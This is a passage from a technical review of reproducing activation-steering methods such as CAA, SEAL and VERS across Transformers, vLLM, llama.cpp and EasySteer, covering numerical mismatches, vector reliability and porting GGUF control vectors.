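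Vitenko lists all 35 token positions and gives the vector's SHA256 checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Recomputing the vector from the saved changes reproduces it bit for bit. Vitenko didn't save the original descriptions. Generating them again gave a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.996 to the first, a difference of about 5 degrees.

The hook also needed checking because it had to find paragraph breaks during generation. Vitenko checked the hook's log of edits to confirm that they fell on the intended tokens. This kind of test would also catch a hook that steers the wrong row of a vLLM batch.

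### Methods that carried over

Xu and colleagues reran SEAL in a steering library, which has been done for few published methods. SEAL uses one vector each for carrying out a reasoning step, reflecting on it and switching to another approach. It adds the first vector and subtracts the other two at the breaks between steps. Following SEAL, Xu and colleagues extracted the vectors from 1,000 mathematics problems and tested them on two models and two sets of problems.

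Replies got shorter in all four tests, and accuracy rose in three. On the harder set, MATH500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 78.4%, with replies 22% shorter. On the easier set, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.5%. The results table doesn't include the scores from the original SEAL paper, so it supports the claim that SEAL works in EasySteer but doesn't show whether EasySteer and the original code give the same result.

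Two results for SEAL could differ because the versions steered different tokens, so anyone comparing them needs to know which tokens each version steered. EasySteer's example code for SEAL steers only at the token for two newlines. Vitenko, who also ran SEAL as a comparison for VERS, notes that Qwen3 usually merges the full stop at the end of a paragraph with the newlines after it, which produces token 382 instead of 271. The VERS hook therefore accepts any token that contains at least two newlines. If the Qwen-based models in EasySteer's test split text in the same way, the example code would miss most paragraph breaks. Xu and colleagues call the code illustrative, and the full script may handle merged tokens.

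EasySteer's repository has replication folders for two more methods. SHARP reduces hallucination in models that read images, and SteerMoE changes which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses. The EasySteer paper gives no scores for either.

The best evidence that a steering method works beyond its original paper comes from Braun and colleagues. They tested CAA on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, using Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They built each vector from 100 contrast pairs and usually tested each setting on 250 texts. CAA changed the topic, sentiment and readability of the summaries in all three model families. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, a coefficient of 2 raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.79, where 0 is neutral, while a prompt asking for a positive tone raised it to 0.27.

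Toxicity, by contrast, typically stayed near zero up to a coefficient of about 2, and beyond that the text tended to break down into repeated toxic words. The original CAA paper also found that large coefficients damage open-ended answers. These results show that CAA can be useful on newer models and a new task, but they are not a test of any of the original paper's numbers.

A search for replications of steering papers found no published test that applies the same steering vector in two tools and compares the scores, though one may exist. For now, the nearest evidence comes from studies that run the same unsteered model in several engines.

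### Why Transformers and vLLM disagree

Pape and colleagues ran five models in Transformers and in five serving engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp. They used the same weights, 16-bit precision and prompts throughout, sent one request at a time, and always chose the most likely next token.

The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points, on school mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.5% in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Much of the gap came from Ollama's defaults, which insert an extra start-of-text marker and apply a repetition penalty of 1.1. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. vgel deliberately chose the same penalty for the repeng steering examples, so anyone comparing tools has to check the setting in both. The extra marker also shifts every token by one position, so a vector meant for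 position 40 would be applied to the token before the intended one.

The same model scored 78.3% in vLLM and 78.2% in llama.cpp, almost the same as in Transformers. Other scores differed more. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Qwen3 30B scored 45.5% in Transformers and 40.2% in vLLM, a difference of about ten questions. On a set of programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher in vLLM, at 25.1% against 20.6%.

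Pape and colleagues compared activations at every layer and found no single layer responsible. Small differences built up through the model until they changed which token was most likely.

Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, explain one source of these differences. Many models use BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only about eight significant binary digits. Suppose a model computes $f$ and then $g$, and let $R$ stand for rounding to BF16. Separate operations round the result in between, whereas a fused operation, which does both steps at once, can keep it at 32-bit precision:

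$$R(g(R(f(x)))) \qquad \text{or} \qquad R(g(f(x)))$$

Eager code adds a layer's output to the residual stream, rounds the sum and then normalises it for the next part of the model. Fused code normalises the unrounded sum and stores a rounded copy for later.

This can make two correct programs apply the same steering vector slightly differently. In an invented example, a layer's MLP adds 6 to an earlier sum of 294 in one coordinate of the residual stream, giving 300, and a steering vector should add 0.8. BF16 numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so when a hook in eager Transformers code adds 0.8 to 300, the result rounds back to 300 and the edit is lost in that coordinate. In vLLM, a hook can add 0.8 to the MLP output before the sum. BF16 numbers near 6 are much closer together, so the edit is kept as about 0.81. The fused operation then normalises 300.81, although the stored copy is still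 300. This would rarely decide whether steering works, because most coordinates are much smaller than 300 and lose far less to rounding.

Ke and colleagues compared vLLM and Transformers on three Qwen-family models, using identical weights and no steering. The log-probability of each generated token differed by 0.0004 to 0.0007 on average. A difference of 0.00065 per token adds up to 0.65 over a 1,000-token reply, which makes a typical reply about 1.9 times as likely in vLLM as in Transformers. Making both programs round at the same points in three parts of the model reduced the gap by only 9% to 26%, so most of it has other causes.

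The mismatch can have serious effects in reinforcement learning, where vLLM often generates the answers and Transformers updates the model. Ke and colleagues found that training collapsed when one program ran compiled code and the other ran in eager mode, but stayed stable when both used the same mode. Steering doesn't repeat an error through thousands of updates as training does, but the result is a good reason to use the same mode for the baseline and the steered run.

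Mixture-of-experts models add a further difficulty because their token probabilities occasionally differ between engines by far more than usual, according to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A likely reason is that two experts sometimes have nearly equal scores, so a rounding difference can change which one processes the token.

### Separating the engine from the steering

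Differences between engines matter most when the steering effect is small. In the original CAA paper, steering raised the probability of the corrigible answer by 26 percentage points, far more than the gaps between Transformers and vLLM above. VERS lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by only 0.82 points while cutting the length of replies by 45.8%, and a change of engine could easily hide or reverse a loss that small.

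Reply length can also change with the serving engine. Without steering, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in Pape and colleagues' tests wrote over 9,000 fewer tokens per GPQA answer in Ollama than in Transformers. On a test of harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded against the same model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. A researcher steering for shorter answers or fewer refusals could mistake either difference for the effect of the vector.

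Researchers can avoid this by running an unsteered baseline in both tools. If $S$ is the average score, the difference due to steering is

$$D = (S_B^{\text{steered}} - S_B^{\text{base}}) - (S_A^{\text{steered}} - S_A^{\text{base}})$$

Suppose a vector raises a score from 0.20 to 0.70 in tool A and from 0.24 to 0.73 in tool B. The steered scores differ by 0.03, but the vector adds 0.50 in A and 0.49 in B, so nearly all of the difference comes from the engines.

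Vitenko follows the same principle within one engine and compares each steered run only with a baseline from the same experiment. Two unsteered runs of Qwen3-1.7B on the same 400 questions scored 90.2% and 91.4%, a difference larger than the accuracy loss from VERS on school mathematics.

### When a vector works on some prompts only

A correct copy of a steering method can still fail on many prompts, because the original does too. Braun and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, among others, as evidence that the effect of steering varies widely between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

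Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for properties of the contrast pairs that predict this. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference $d_k$ and the steering vector $v$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos(d_k, v)$$

A value near 1 means that all the pairs point the same way. Clearer separation of the two groups of activations along the line between their means also predicted more successful steering.

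*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured separation differently from Braun, which could explain why it appears to contradict the second finding. Across 50 behaviours, it found no meaningful relationship between steering quality and the distance between the positive and negative examples. Braun measured separation relative to how widely the activations spread. For example, two behaviours can both have positive and negative means that are 10 apart. If the activations spread by 2 around the means for one behaviour and by 20 for the other, the positive and negative groups hardly overlap in the first case and overlap almost completely in the second.

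Results also depend on the model, even when the code stays the same. Xu and colleagues used EasySteer to test five methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. PCA raised multiple-choice accuracy by 12.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 4.2 on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For open-ended answers, LoReFT worked best on Qwen and CAA worked best on Llama.

Scores for individual prompts help distinguish these effects from a bug. Suppose a vector works on 70 of 100 prompts in the original tool and backfires on the other 30. If it backfires on mostly the same 30 in the new tool, the new code is probably right. If it works only on the first prompt of each batch, the code is almost certainly wrong. A weaker effect on every prompt suggests a mistake in the coefficient or the normalisation. Pape and colleagues recommend that researchers publish scores for each test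 item so that others can run better statistical tests. For steering, these scores would also make it easier to find errors in reimplemented code.

### Vectors that people can download

Reusing a vector takes less work than repeating a method, if someone has published a vector for the right model. EasySteer's library has ready-made vectors and examples in eight areas: safety, reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness, language, sentiment, personality and style. Each example covers every step from the data to the steered reply and describes what the user should expect.

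The EasySteer paper shows one example reply for each area. A knowledge vector makes a model name Paris as the capital of the UK, a language vector makes Gemma introduce itself in Chinese, and a happiness vector makes a model describe a dog's death as a joyful occasion. These examples can help check that an installation works, but they don't show how often a vector succeeds or what else it changes.

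EasySteer can also fetch vectors from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the features of sparse autoencoders. The user searches the feature labels with a description of a concept and picks a feature. The steering vector is that feature's column in the autoencoder's decoder, the matrix that turns features back into activations. Users still have to find a suitable strength, and the AxBench results show that a matching label doesn't guarantee a good steering vector.

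Other people publish single vectors, such as Vivy1's control vector for Gemma 4 and the refusal vector that the OrigaMI team reused in its tests.

Researchers can sometimes adapt a vector to another model. Vitenko built the VERS vector for Qwen3-1.7B and fitted a map from its activations to those of larger Qwen3 models. The map multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant $c$. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels out:

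$$(Wh_1 + c) - (Wh_2 + c) = W(h_1 - h_2)$$

The new vector is $Wv$, rescaled to length 1. With the strength tuned for each model, it shortened answers to 400 math questions by 30% to 35%, even on a model with 235 billion parameters. A vector built directly on the 8-billion-parameter model had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.958).

Accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size, including the original, so the map isn't the main cause of that loss. But a second vector, made from a mean difference, failed Vitenko's accuracy test at every strength when moved to a 30-billion-parameter model. So the method has worked for one vector within one family of models.

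### Moving a GGUF vector into vLLM

EasySteer reads GGUF. The code for SEAL loads files such as `execution.gguf`, and sets the layer, scale, trigger token and steering algorithm for each one by hand. A user who has the repeng honesty vector for Mistral-7B, and wants to apply it in vLLM, has to do the same:

```python
llm = LLM(model=model_name, enable_steer_vector=True,
          enforce_eager=True, enable_prefix_caching=False)

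honest = SteerVectorRequest(
    "honest", 1,
    steer_vector_local_path="honest.gguf",
    scale=2.0,
    target_layers=list(range(15, 28)),
    prefill_trigger_tokens=[-1],
    generate_trigger_tokens=[-1],
)
params = SamplingParams(temperature=0, max_tokens=128,
                        repetition_penalty=1.1)
llm.generate(prompt, sampling_params=params,
             steer_vector_request=honest)
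```

Apart from the vector, almost everything here comes from outside the file:

| What the user supplies | Value | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | The release that produced the vector | The original script |
| Chat template | Mistral's instruction tags | The original script |
| Layers | 15 to 27 | The list given to `ControlModel` |
| Scale | 2 | The call to `set_control` |
| Tokens | The whole prompt and reply | The behaviour of repeng's wrapper |
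| Repetition penalty | 1.1 | The original generation settings |
| Prefix caching | Off | A precaution in vLLM |

Someone who downloads only `honest.gguf` has none of the first six values. The file would load anyway, and EasySteer would produce text.

The user should also check that both programs number the layers the same way. One simple test is to make a copy of the file in which every vector except `direction.15` is zero, then run EasySteer with steering at layer 15 and a very high scale. If the reply doesn't change, EasySteer has probably used a different vector for that layer.

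llama.cpp's own generator stores the vector from block 14 as `direction.15`, so a user loading the file into vLLM also has to choose between applying it at block 15, as llama.cpp does, and at block 14, where it was extracted. The vector may also have been extracted from a model with four-bit weights, while vLLM runs the 16-bit model.

The other plug-ins need the file converted first. With vLLM-Lens, for example, a short script would have to read the 13 vectors from the file and send each one along with the layer it applies to.

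The user can check whether the move worked by scoring the same prompts in repeng and EasySteer, with and without the vector, and computing $D$. Doing this with one published vector and a hundred prompts would also provide the cross-tool test that the literature seems to lack.

### Why researchers write their own code

A plain hook is often enough for a single experiment, and with a library the user would still have to supply most of the settings in the table above.

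New methods may also not fit the existing tools. Heyman and Vandeputte compute the strength at each token from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\,v$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the method steers some tokens strongly and leaves others unchanged. It takes this form because a steering prompt was found to change some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all. Each steered layer needs $w$ and $b$ as well as $v$, and a GGUF control vector has no standard place for $w$ or $b$. VERS needs a rule for finding paragraph breaks and leaves the first 255 generated tokens unsteered. EasySteer's interface could support either method through a new class, which someone would still have to write.

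A shared tool can also tie a project to old software. EasySteer requires a particular vLLM commit, and repeng and pyvene have had no new release for well over a year. Abandoned projects are common among the engines too. Of the 200 that Pape and colleagues counted, 44 had nothing added to their main code in six months.

Coding agents strengthen the case for a custom hook, since they can write one in minutes and adapt it when Transformers or vLLM changes. They can just as easily turn a method into an EasySteer class, but the author gains little from that if nobody else is likely to use the class.

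Writing new hooks mostly causes problems for other people. Each new hook can steer only the first prompt in a batch, read from padding tokens, or measure one of vLLM's two tensors instead of their sum. None of these mistakes stops the program, so neither a person nor an agent will notice them just by running the code. An error in a shared library affects everyone who uses it, but one user's bug report can lead to a fix for all of them, whereas ten people have to find the same error if it is in ten separate repositories.

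Separate code also makes it harder to compare papers. If two teams report different results for CAA, a reader has to check the layers, tokens, scaling and engine in both repositories before concluding anything about the models. This check can take longer than writing either hook did, and it is impossible if either team hasn't released its code.
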